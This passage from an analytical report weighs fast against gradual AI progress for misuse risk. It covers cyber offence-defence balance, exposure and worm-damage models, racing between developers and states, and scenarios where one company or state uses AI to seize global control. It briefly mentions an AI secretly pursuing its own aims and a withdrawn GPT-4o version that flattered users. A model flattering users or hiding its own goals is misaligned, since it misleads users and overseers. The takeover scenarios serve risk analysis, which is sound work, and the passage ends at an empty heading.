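Martin doubts parts of his own scenario. If the danger were obvious, governments might control the relevant capabilities tightly. They would also have far more computing power than a terrorist cell, and they could prepare shelters and emergency services. He found a few ways dangerous capabilities might spread widely, but none that could cause a global catastrophe without materials that are hard to get. He didn't score the scenario's severity higher partly because few people want to kill everyone.

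A takeoff that lasts ten years instead of one also adds nine years of danger only if misuse becomes much harder once far-superhuman AI exists. If offenders can get that AI too, they will continue with better tools. Martin accepts this possibility, writing that the scenario could still happen after AI has transformed the world, if obedient AI agents spread everywhere without good oversight and nobody uses AI to reduce the risk.

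In Bostrom's terms, a period of vulnerability closes when people can afford technology that prevents unacceptable damage, and it never closes if no such technology is possible. People who prefer a fast takeoff because it shortens exposure are therefore betting that superhuman AI will either provide good defences and get them installed in every neglected hospital and water plant, or let somebody stop everyone else's attacks. If neither happens, a fast takeoff only makes the more dangerous tools available sooner.

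### Do attackers gain more from each improvement?

In Kapoor and Narayanan's example, a fraudster can use a new model the day he gets it, while his bank is still testing it. The example suggests that attackers gain most from a long series of improvements. Whether they do depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine reasons that other writers had given for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, then considered how AI might change each one.

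Defenders need their fixes to be reliable, because a security update that crashes the computers it protects can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many other industries. If a company's users will tolerate only one restart a day, the company can't install new fixes every hour, even if AI can write them that quickly. An attacker can accept many failures because one success may be enough, although each failure risks exposing his methods.

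Defenders also have to cover everything, while attackers choose whom to attack, when, and for what purpose. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds and blocks a million ways into a system, and an attacker's weaker AI that finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. But this assumes that the two AIs search more or less at random. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does and more, the attacker needs an equally strong AI. Many attacks also need several flaws, so a single gap may not be enough.

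Defenders have advantages too. They decide how to build their networks and what to leave disconnected. They can keep backups and manual controls, which limit the damage from even a perfect attack. They can watch almost everything that happens on their own machines and openly run a large AI model there, while an intruder who tried to run one would risk detection. However, this advantage disappears when attackers use their own computers to search publicly available software for flaws. Defenders also greatly outnumber attackers and can share what they learn, whereas an attacker who shares a technique risks alerting the defenders it works against.

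AI could strengthen several of these advantages. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could protect itself as well as the best-defended large companies do now. A small clinic might even become a harder target than a large hospital, because it has less to attack. If defenders' AI finds and fixes most undiscovered flaws, even a superhuman attacker may have little left to exploit. Specialists usually think the best attackers can get into anything given enough time, but that depends on there being many undiscovered flaws.

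He also answers the worry about adoption by arguing that attackers are already fast, so extra speed may help defenders more, especially in installing existing fixes. That would help a hospital whose two IT staff haven't got to those fixes, but not one that can't switch its equipment off to install them. Replacing staff with AI could also leave a plant with nobody who knows how to run it by hand after an attack.

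A state can take months to break into another country's infrastructure, which limits the use of such intrusions in a sudden war. If AI shortened this to days, the victim would get less warning, even if AI sped up defence more than attack.

Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help. Most of his asymmetries also have little to do with how fast AI improves. Attackers choose their victims, for example, however fast models improve. The effect of delayed adoption does depend on speed, but not in a way that supports the argument. If criminals adopt each new model a year before hospitals do, halving the pace of AI halves their lead in capability but doubles the time AI takes to reach any given level, so criminals have a smaller lead for longer.

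Which of these is worse depends on the crime. A small lead is enough to defraud careless people, so a long period with a small lead suits ordinary fraudsters. Breaking into a well-run bank may take a large lead, which criminals would have only if AI improved quickly or the bank was very slow to adopt it.

### Could one powerful actor stop the rest?

A fast takeoff might end ordinary misuse by giving one company or government what researchers call a decisive lead, meaning that nobody could stop it from taking control of the world. The leader could then repair the world's software, deny other people the computers that strong AI needs, and watch for anyone preparing an attack. This would provide the extremely effective policing that Bostrom considers one way to stabilize a vulnerable world.

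Martin describes how this might go wrong in a scenario called "Authoritarian Pivotal Act". A company secretly builds an obedient superintelligent AI and fears that less careful rivals are close behind. The company makes the main industries depend on it, steers public opinion, and uses drones to disable the armed forces of countries that resist. Within months it has become a world government. The company meant to prevent an AI disaster, but over the years its government turns into a permanent surveillance regime that crushes dissent.

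A fast takeoff of this kind replaces many small misusers with one very powerful one. Under the resulting regime, a pensioner may be safe from phone fraud, but everyone depends on the goodwill of one small group that no police force can investigate. Courts, insurers and rival governments can limit the damage when a fraud ring robs thousands of people, but nobody is left to limit it when a world government abuses its power and harms everyone at once.

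Martin gives the company's takeover 3 out of 10 for plausibility and 4 for severity, both lower than his scores for "21st Century Visigoths", so the exchange might look worthwhile. But when he scores severity, he assumes that the AI isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, and he thinks such a company would probably want humanity to survive. He gives world conquest by a totalitarian state a severity of 6. Some people argue that a group careful enough to make superintelligent AI obedient would probably have good motives too, but Martin replies that relying on this would be extremely foolish.

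Kokotajlo, who compared AI with the European conquests, argues that a gradual takeoff can also leave one actor with a decisive advantage. The advantage depends on the length of the lead multiplied by the pace of progress. If AI makes technology advance 20 times as fast as it used to, a lead of 18 months is worth 30 years of earlier progress. An army with equipment 30 years more advanced might well beat a much larger one, even if there was never a sudden jump in capability. A three-year lead at a moderate pace can matter as much as a three-month lead at twelve times that pace.

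But a long lead is hard to keep because rivals copy and steal. Martin considers it fairly unlikely that one country could get the equivalent of a century ahead. His conquest scenario requires a takeoff slow enough for a country to build a large lead, but fast enough for that lead to matter.

Nuclear weapons may also limit what a state can do with a lead in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive lead could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. Its AI would have to find and destroy every weapon at the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand, while the other side used decoys and moved its missiles. If Fearon is right, a dominant state might be able to suppress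 criminals at home and in weak countries, but not the intelligence services of its nuclear rivals or the gangs they shelter.

### Racing to prevent misuse

The hope that a well-meaning leader could prevent misuse gives AI developers a reason to hurry. A developer might trust itself with powerful AI but expect its rivals to misuse it or let others misuse it. It then wants to be first, even if it would prefer that nobody built such AI for another ten years. Developers with good intentions can reason this way, and the more they fear misuse by others, the more reason they have to hurry.

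Hurrying also raises the risk of accidents, including losing control of the AI. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophic misuse at 20% if its rival wins and 5% if it wins itself. If hurrying raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the overall risk of catastrophic misuse falls by 1.5 percentage points (10% of the 15-point difference). If hurrying also adds more than 1.5 points to the risk of a catastrophic accident, the developer has made things worse by its own estimates. And if the rival reasons the same way and hurries too, each is back to a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of an accident has risen without any reduction in the risk of misuse.

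Racing will seem attractive to a developer who thinks accidents are very unlikely and terrible to one who thinks control is an unsolved problem. They disagree mainly about pace, and can still agree on many other precautions. Outside audits, protection against theft and safeguards that users can't easily remove all reduce the risk of both accidents and misuse.

Some evidence suggests that competition has made developers less careful. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy in 2025 under which the company might relax its safeguards if others did. The time that companies allowed for outside testing before a release had fallen to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies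 would be fixing more known faults before release, and he saw the opposite. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. These examples show companies hurrying because of competition in general rather than fear of misuse, but they suggest that hurrying leaves more faults unfixed whatever the motive.

### States: is a long race or a short one more dangerous?

Governments face a similar choice about speed, with the added problem that they can attack each other. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. They can count missiles, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. When one state can't tell whether another's new system is for defence or attack, it assumes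 the worst and builds up its own, which frightens the other. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She therefore thinks that moving quickly could be safer, provided key governments and companies can see roughly how far others have got. They might judge this from published test results, estimates of computing power, or data centres' energy use. She also hopes that AGI itself would calm crises by simulating how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions and warning leaders about consequences they had missed.

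Her condition is hard to meet. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage, and that China, for example, might prefer secrecy. An AI that makes confident mistakes could also push leaders towards a war they would otherwise have avoided. If governments race and cannot see each other's progress, rapid AI growth leaves them too little time to find out what is happening.

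Brundage thinks that competition at this speed risks disaster. He expects governments to give AI more military decisions for fear of being slower than their rivals. Two automated systems could then escalate a small clash into what he calls a flash war before any person understands what has happened. He also worries that terrorists and criminals, who don't need the best AI, may get a model good enough for a crippling cyberattack well before effective global safeguards exist.

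Both writers appeal to the Cold War, but Kreps emphasises the danger of its uncertain early years, while Brundage emphasises how long the superpowers needed to develop stable deterrence, open communication between their militaries and agree on confidence-building measures. Bostrom's account of the same period supports part of each view. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. New technology made deterrence safer, as Kreps hopes AGI will, but it took about twenty years for both sides to have weapons, especially submarines, that could survive a first strike.

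The two also disagree about dates, which matters because Kreps's case for speed is stronger the further away AGI is. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so for her the alternative to hurrying is decades of suspicion. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period is already short, and hurrying would remove a year or two of suspicion but make preparation much worse.

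### Fear of a rival's breakthrough

A government that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive lead has a reason to act before that happens. Its options short of war include breaking into the rival's computers, spoiling a training run and damaging a data centre's power supply.

Suppose a government rates the harm from its rival's dominance at 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is about to achieve it. The expected harm from waiting is 10, so an air strike that would bring retaliation rated at 30 is worse than waiting. But a cyberattack that the government can plausibly deny might have an expected harm of only 3, and if it would work, the government may go ahead. If the attackers use AI, this is misuse by a state, even if the government sees it as self-defence.

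The calculation depends on what the government believes, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, who studies how to prevent attacks on AGI projects, stresses that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about the technology, regardless of what it can really do. A secret project that is years from success could still provoke an attack. In one of Martin's war scenarios, the United States and China both believe that takeoff will be so fast that a lead of a few months would bring absolute dominance. The scenario doesn't depend on whether they are right. Expecting a fast takeoff could therefore cause a conflict even if takeoff is actually slow.

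Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, no state would bid for dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This deterrence works only if each side notices a bid in time and they agree on what counts as one. The secrecy that worries Kreps makes both difficult, and a state that mistook an ordinary commercial project for a bid might attack it.

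Mueller instead considers how to stop the sabotage. A state can protect its data centres so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open or sharing technology. Threats work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection works better, but it undermines the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues want, because a state can safely bid for dominance if nobody can sabotage its project. When a government protects its data centres against thieves, its rivals may suspect that it is preparing such a bid.

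Gradual growth gives rivals more occasions to panic than fast growth does, but also more time on each occasion to negotiate and to find out whether their fears are justified.

### How the effect differs by actor

The same change in speed can raise the risk from one kind of actor and lower it from another. Each direction in the table holds only if the assumption beside it is true.

| Actor | Effect of gradual growth, compared with fast growth | Assumption |
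|---|---|---|
| Individual offenders | More misuse in total, because more people try for longer | Superhuman AI brings good defences or ends offenders' access to strong tools |
| Organised crime | A smaller lead over victims, for a longer time | Gangs adopt each new model before their victims do, and the delay stays the same |
| States, if rivals can see each other's progress | More risk of miscalculation | The ambiguous period would otherwise be short, and AGI calms crises, as Kreps hopes |
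| States, if rivals can't see each other's progress | Less risk of a hasty attack or a flash war | Governments use the extra time to set standards and check compliance, as Brundage proposes |
| One dominant company or state | Less likely to emerge, so less risk of unchecked abuse but also less suppression of other people's misuse | Rivals copy or steal advances quickly enough to keep the leader's advantage small |

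## Models of speed, diffusion and exposure

Whether gradual growth helps defenders or attackers depends partly on quantities people can estimate, such as how long a capability takes to spread and how quickly organisations repair their systems. Several simple models connect these quantities to the speed of AI progress. The models make it easier to see which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they can't predict next year's losses from cybercrime.

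### Why leaders find dangerous capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the amount of money *i* that a developer spends on computing power to train a model. The performance *p* of the resulting model is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and depends on the available hardware. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and depends on the training algorithms. Both improve over time because chips do more operations per dollar and researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same performance.

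This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model each year. So the same improvement that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the richest developers train a better one.

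A rough calculation illustrates both effects. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If they also held for a language model that cost $100 million to train (an invented figure, though GPT-4 reportedly cost up to that much), matching the model would cost about $28 million a year later, $2.2 million after three years and under $200,000 after five. But a leading developer that still spent $100 million after three years would get performance that would have cost $4.5 billion at the start.

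If a dangerous capability appears at some level of performance, the developers that spend the most will usually reach that level first. Smaller developers reach it later, and by then the leader may have a more dangerous capability that nobody else has. Exceptions include specialised biology models that need little computing power. A developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until users find out.

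In a summary of their paper *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". It is the part of Toner's adaptation buffer that remains once a leader has the capability. They want leading developers to use this period to warn governments and supply defensive tools.

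The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, and those developers increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. Both trends widen the leaders' advantage.

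The third assumption matters most for misuse because hardly any criminals train their own models. The lag a fraud ring faces therefore depends much less on its own budget than on the budget and policy of the capable developer most willing to publish its model.

### Do cheap models catch up?

A leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company gains little by spending more on it, and everyone else can catch up.

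*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will happen much more widely. It compares a developer whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the richer developer's grows 14-fold.

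They measure performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If *C* is effective computing power, the loss is

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in computing power removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. Nobody can get below the floor, so both developers end up close to it.

With these inputs, the gap between the two losses peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the richer developer spends about $340 million on training in the tenth year and the meek one still spends $1,000. After twenty years the gap is 0.01. The timing is much less certain than the eventual narrowing. With an older estimate of the exponent, the peak comes after roughly ten years.

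Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for convergence and called the data inconclusive. The best models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models overall, but when they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubted that their result would hold for models that learn from their own synthetic data instead of human text, or in contests where a small advantage decides who wins.

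A year later, most of the same group explained why different measures can give opposite answers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if performance has an upper limit, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up, even with a rival whose spending grows exponentially. If performance has no limit, the gap usually persists, and closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with computing power (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power).

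The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If its error rate is 0.5%, it can manage about 138. Now suppose both models become ten times as reliable, with error rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The difference in error rates has shrunk from half a percentage point to a twentieth of one, but the difference in task length has grown from 69 steps to 693. (The error rates here are invented, but Fogelson and colleagues use the same relationship to explain time horizons.)

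For misuse, the right measure depends on the crime. A model is either good enough to run a convincing phishing campaign or it isn't, and cheap models will eventually be good enough. Fogelson and colleagues use this example to show that most of the harm from a capability may become possible at a fixed threshold. But they point out that other quantities, such as how many targets someone can attack and how fast, may have no limit. Success may also depend on being better than the defender, in which case reaching last year's frontier isn't enough.

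Using measured rates of progress, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer on a fixed budget advances through the same capabilities as the frontier at about 55% of the speed. If the frontier reaches a capability two years after the starting date, the fixed-budget developer reaches it about 1.6 years after the frontier does. If the frontier takes five years, the delay is about four years. Open-weight models have lagged the frontier by much less, partly because their developers have also increased their spending.

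Gundlach and colleagues conclude that faster progress at the frontier might improve safety. Before cheap models catch up, there may be a "governance window" in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers. If a careful organisation greatly increases its investment, it gets powerful models long before the public does and has longer to study them. This benefit depends on the extra progress staying with the careful organisation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a small group could also use the window to accumulate power.

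### A larger lead and less time

If the lag stays the same, faster growth increases the leaders' advantage in capability. Suppose followers get each capability six months after leaders, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *D* months. Leaders can then complete tasks 2^(6/D) times as long as followers can. The next section explains where the lag and the two doubling times in this table come from.

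| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's task length relative to followers' | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Time for followers to go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks | 24 months | 14 months |

Faster growth produces the larger lead but leaves less time at each level of capability. If a security team needs a year to learn to deal with attackers who can automate one-hour tasks, it will then have almost another year before attackers can automate eight-hour tasks under slower growth, but only about two months under faster growth.

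The calculation assumes that defenders use the leader's model on the day it appears. Suppose instead that a bank takes *a* months to adopt each new model, while criminals use each open-weight model immediately. The bank's advantage is then 2^((6−a)/D). If adoption takes three months, the bank can automate tasks 1.3 times as long as those the criminals can automate when growth is slower, and 1.6 times as long when it is faster. If adoption takes six months, the bank has no advantage at either speed.

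If the bank takes nine months, its tools can complete tasks 77% as long as the criminals' tools can under slower growth, but only 64% as long under faster growth. Faster growth therefore increases the advantage of whichever side gets new models first. A large bank with early access to frontier models will usually get them before criminals do, while a school that buys new software every three years will usually get them after criminals do.

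Task length is also an imperfect measure of advantage. A bank may only need to recognise a stolen card, and cheap models already do that well enough, so a longer time horizon would help it very little. A team searching complicated software for undiscovered flaws may benefit much more.

### How many systems remain exposed?

A better model protects nobody until someone acts on what it finds. Suppose that a leader's model discovers a flaw in widely used software, and attackers can exploit it only when they get a similar model *L* months later. Some fraction *u* of the affected organisations never repair it. Among the rest, the number of unrepaired systems halves every *h* months. The share still exposed when the attackers arrive is

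u + (1 − u) × 2^(−L/h)

This example uses invented values of 20% for *u* and three months for *h*; a later section covers real repair data. With a lag of six months, the share of systems that are repairable but still exposed halves twice, from 80% to 20%. Adding the 20% that nobody will ever repair gives 40%. With a lag of twelve months, the total is 25%, and it never falls below 20%, however long the lag.

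Extra time therefore helps much more at first than later. Lengthening the lag from six months to twelve reduces exposure by 15 percentage points, but adding another year reduces it by less than five. After the first year, halving the share of systems that nobody repairs would reduce exposure more than doubling the lag would, bringing it down to about 16%. A government could do this, for example, by paying to replace old hospital computers.

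Faster repair reduces exposure, as a longer lag does. If AI helped organisations install fixes twice as fast, cutting *h* to a month and a half, exposure after six months would be 25%, the same as with a twelve-month lag and the original repair speed.

The speed of AI progress isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it changes one of the inputs. Better AI could write and test repairs faster, reducing *h*. But faster progress could also mean that new models find new flaws more often, and a hospital's IT staff who have time for only a certain number of repairs each month would then fall behind. If twice as many flaws doubled *h* to six months, 60% of systems rather than 40% would still be exposed after a six-month lag.

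The formula also assumes that defenders hear about the flaw immediately and that attackers can't find it any other way. If the developer takes two months to tell the software's maker, the effective lag falls to four months. If a foreign intelligence service already knows about the flaw, there is no lag for that attacker, and repair is urgent regardless of progress in frontier AI.

### How long does the danger last?

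Exposure at a single moment doesn't measure how much risk builds up over a whole takeoff. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk, which accumulates over time, from step risk, which comes from a transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to delay. Delaying superintelligence may reduce the step risk if people use the time for safety work, but it also leaves more time for other dangers to cause a catastrophe.

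Suppose the annual hazard of catastrophic misuse is 2% while AI is strong but not yet superhuman. If *H* is the total hazard over that period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The table compares a two-year takeoff with a ten-year one. All the inputs are invented.

| Annual hazard | Risk over two years | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 3.9% | 18.1% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every three years | 3.2% | 7.5% |
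| Starts at 2%, halves every year | 2.1% | 2.8% |

If defences don't improve, a ten-year takeoff carries almost five times the risk of a two-year one. But if the hazard halves every year, the extra eight years add little, because most of the risk comes in the first two.

The shorter takeoff has the lower risk in every row because the table assumes that superhuman AI ends the danger and that defences improve equally fast in either takeoff. If defences improve only in the longer takeoff, it can be the safer one. A ten-year takeoff in which the hazard halves every year (2.8%) is safer than a two-year takeoff in which the hazard doesn't fall at all (3.9%). The two are about equally risky if the hazard in the ten-year takeoff halves every 17 months.

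Step risk can reverse the comparison again. Suppose the transition to superhuman AI has a 10% chance of catastrophe if it takes two years and 3% if it takes ten. With a constant 2% annual misuse hazard, the total risk is 13.5% for the two-year takeoff and 20.6% for the ten-year one. The ten-year figure falls to 5.8% if the hazard halves every year during that takeoff. The argument for a gradual takeoff based on step risk therefore depends on how quickly defences improve.

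Ordinary crime doesn't end the world, so its losses add up over time. If AI-enabled fraud losses stay at $10 billion a year, they total $20 billion over a two-year takeoff and $100 billion over a ten-year one. If losses start at that rate but decline continuously, halving every year, the ten-year total is about $14 billion. These totals assume that the losses stop when takeoff ends.

### Can faster growth reduce total risk?

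Economists have studied a more general version of this problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider catastrophes that cause human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. The total hazard is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the probability of survival is e^(−X). The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator. Faster progress through a dangerous range of technology means less time there, and so less risk.

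The first row of the table shows that if the world has to pass through a stage with a constant 2% hazard, it is safer to spend two years there than ten. Faster progress may make the more dangerous technology arrive sooner, so the risk this year can rise even while the total risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that stopping permanently at any level with a positive annual hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

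Speed helps only if the future eventually becomes safe. If the hazard does not fall towards zero quickly enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is inevitable, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growing wealth could make the future safer. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government would spend a larger share of output on safety. Risk might then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Expecting a richer future also gives people a reason to spend more on safety now.

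But they give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. Suppose technology gets more dangerous as it advances, while protective policies improve only with the passage of time. Let the hazard be A × (1 + t)^(−2), where *t* is years from now and the second factor represents the policies. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If *A* grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the result for a range of exponents, and these two are illustrative choices from it.)

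This example fits much of cybersecurity better than their simplest model does. When an AI company moves faster, a water utility doesn't replace its control equipment sooner, and a legislature doesn't meet more often. Their reassuring result applies when everything relevant to risk, including the defences, speeds up equally, but an acceleration in AI alone speeds up only some of it.

Their optimistic account of policy also assumes a planner who weighs the benefits of technology against the danger. No single planner does this in cybersecurity, and a supplier whose flaw lets criminals into a hospital usually bears little of the loss. Catastrophic risk may give governments a strong enough reason to intervene, but ordinary ransomware often hasn't been enough.

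Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from developing technology rather than having it. If each discovery carries the same risk however fast researchers work, speed does not directly change the total risk. But if running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous than running them one after another, speed can increase the risk, although better policy might compensate. For AI misuse, releasing three powerful models at once might be worse than releasing them a year apart, because defenders would have less time to learn from each.

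In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a reason to doubt that slower growth is always safer, but it doesn't show that any particular acceleration in AI would reduce crime.

### When both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders will both use better AI, so the risk also depends on how the balance between them changes as both become more capable. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea of an offence-defence balance to cybersecurity in 2019. They argued that for attacks on software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

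Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws he has found and the defender has missed. The expected number of such flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p).

If an attacker and a defender each find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker can use about nine. If each finds half, the attacker can use 25, but the number falls to about nine at 90% and about one at 99%. A small improvement on both sides helps the attacker when both are weak, because they mostly find different flaws. Once both are strong, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

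In this example, the dangerous period is when AI finds many flaws but far from all of them. Faster growth would shorten this period, but only if defenders installed their repairs as fast as AI improved.

*Uplifted Attackers* stresses that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. In the example, a defender who does nothing faces more usable flaws with every improvement in the attacker's AI, from ten to 50 to 90. If a defender finds flaws as well as the attacker does but fixes only 80% of them, the number of usable flaws rises to about 31, then falls to 20 when both sides find everything. Better AI can reduce those last 20 only if it also helps get more fixes installed.

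The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues report that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, are likely to favour offence as investment grows. Pilz and colleagues think some AI capabilities may do the same. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

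Lohn notes that people use the phrase "offence-defence balance" to mean the cost of attacking and defending, the amount of damage, or the difficulty of an attack. More investment could make successful attacks rarer but more destructive, so defenders would be winning by one measure and losing by another. Lohn thinks finding ways to push the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours.

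That can be hard to do deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance unpredictably. A company can use a tool to find flaws and fix them, but anyone who steals the tool can use it to find flaws to exploit.

The relative speed of attacker and defender during an attack can matter more than how much each invests. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must overcome several defences before being detected. In this model, the chance of at least one breach is very sensitive to the speed of detection relative to the attack.

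In a simplified version with invented numbers, an attacker faces ten independent defences. If attack and detection are equally fast on average, he has an even chance of getting past each defence before anyone notices, and he gets past all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI makes him twice as fast and detection doesn't improve, his chance at each defence rises to two in three, and he succeeds about once in 58 attempts. The defender would then need 17 defences instead of ten to bring his success rate back to about once in 1,000.

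The paper doesn't predict whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Many steps on both sides are already fast and may be hard to accelerate. Defenders can also slow an attack down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or limiting how much data can leave a network at once. These limits work against a faster attacker even if the defender doesn't have a faster AI.

### From capability to damage

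The harm a capability could do depends on more than who can use it. Halstead and Righetti (2026) model the risk of one kind of attack, data-damaging worms, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. These worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have caused roughly $100 billion.

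The model has three parts: how many people could launch such an attack, how willing they are to do so, and how much damage would follow. Halstead and Righetti think that one difficult technical step, developing what they call an "elite exploit", now prevents most people from launching a major worm. They therefore ask what would happen if AI made it much easier.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 moderately skilled hackers, each of whom would have a 1% chance per year of releasing a worm if he could build one, and that an average worm causes $4 billion of damage. If only one of the hackers can build a worm, the expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI enables 25 of them to build one, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that states, which can build worms with or without AI, cause an expected $500 million of damage a year. The total then rises from $540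 million to $1.5 billion, less than threefold, although 25 times as many hackers can build a worm.

Halstead and Righetti based their own estimates on their analysis and a survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. Respondents compared a baseline with no further AI progress to a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. By default, the scenario assumes an open-weight model with no safeguards.

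In the risk model, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the risk directly, rather than through the three parts, their estimates rose by a factor of about three to five. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. But only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, and they disagreed considerably about how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti say the figures are a guide only to the order of magnitude.

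They also asked whether giving trusted defenders a four-month head start would help. The median respondent thought it would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was long enough. The exposure formula gives one reason for doubt. If a fifth of systems never get repaired and the rest have a repair half-life of three months, 52% are still exposed after four months. Doubling the head start would reduce this to 33%. Both percentages depend on the invented repair figures, and a worm may be able to spread widely even if far fewer than half of all systems are exposed.

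The worm model compares two levels of AI capability in the same year, so it doesn't include the speed of AI progress. Speed affects when the more dangerous scenario arrives and how much defenders have done by then. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic's Mythos model greatly improved on earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their condition yet, because Anthropic hasn't released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they can't rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it. If one did, a hospital that had planned its repairs around 2031 would have years less than it expected.

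## Controlled tests of how fast attack and defence are improving

Several groups have used controlled tests to measure two inputs to the models above: how quickly AI's hacking ability grows and how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Far fewer have measured how quickly AI's defensive ability grows, although that is just as important to the argument about speed.

### Cyber time horizons

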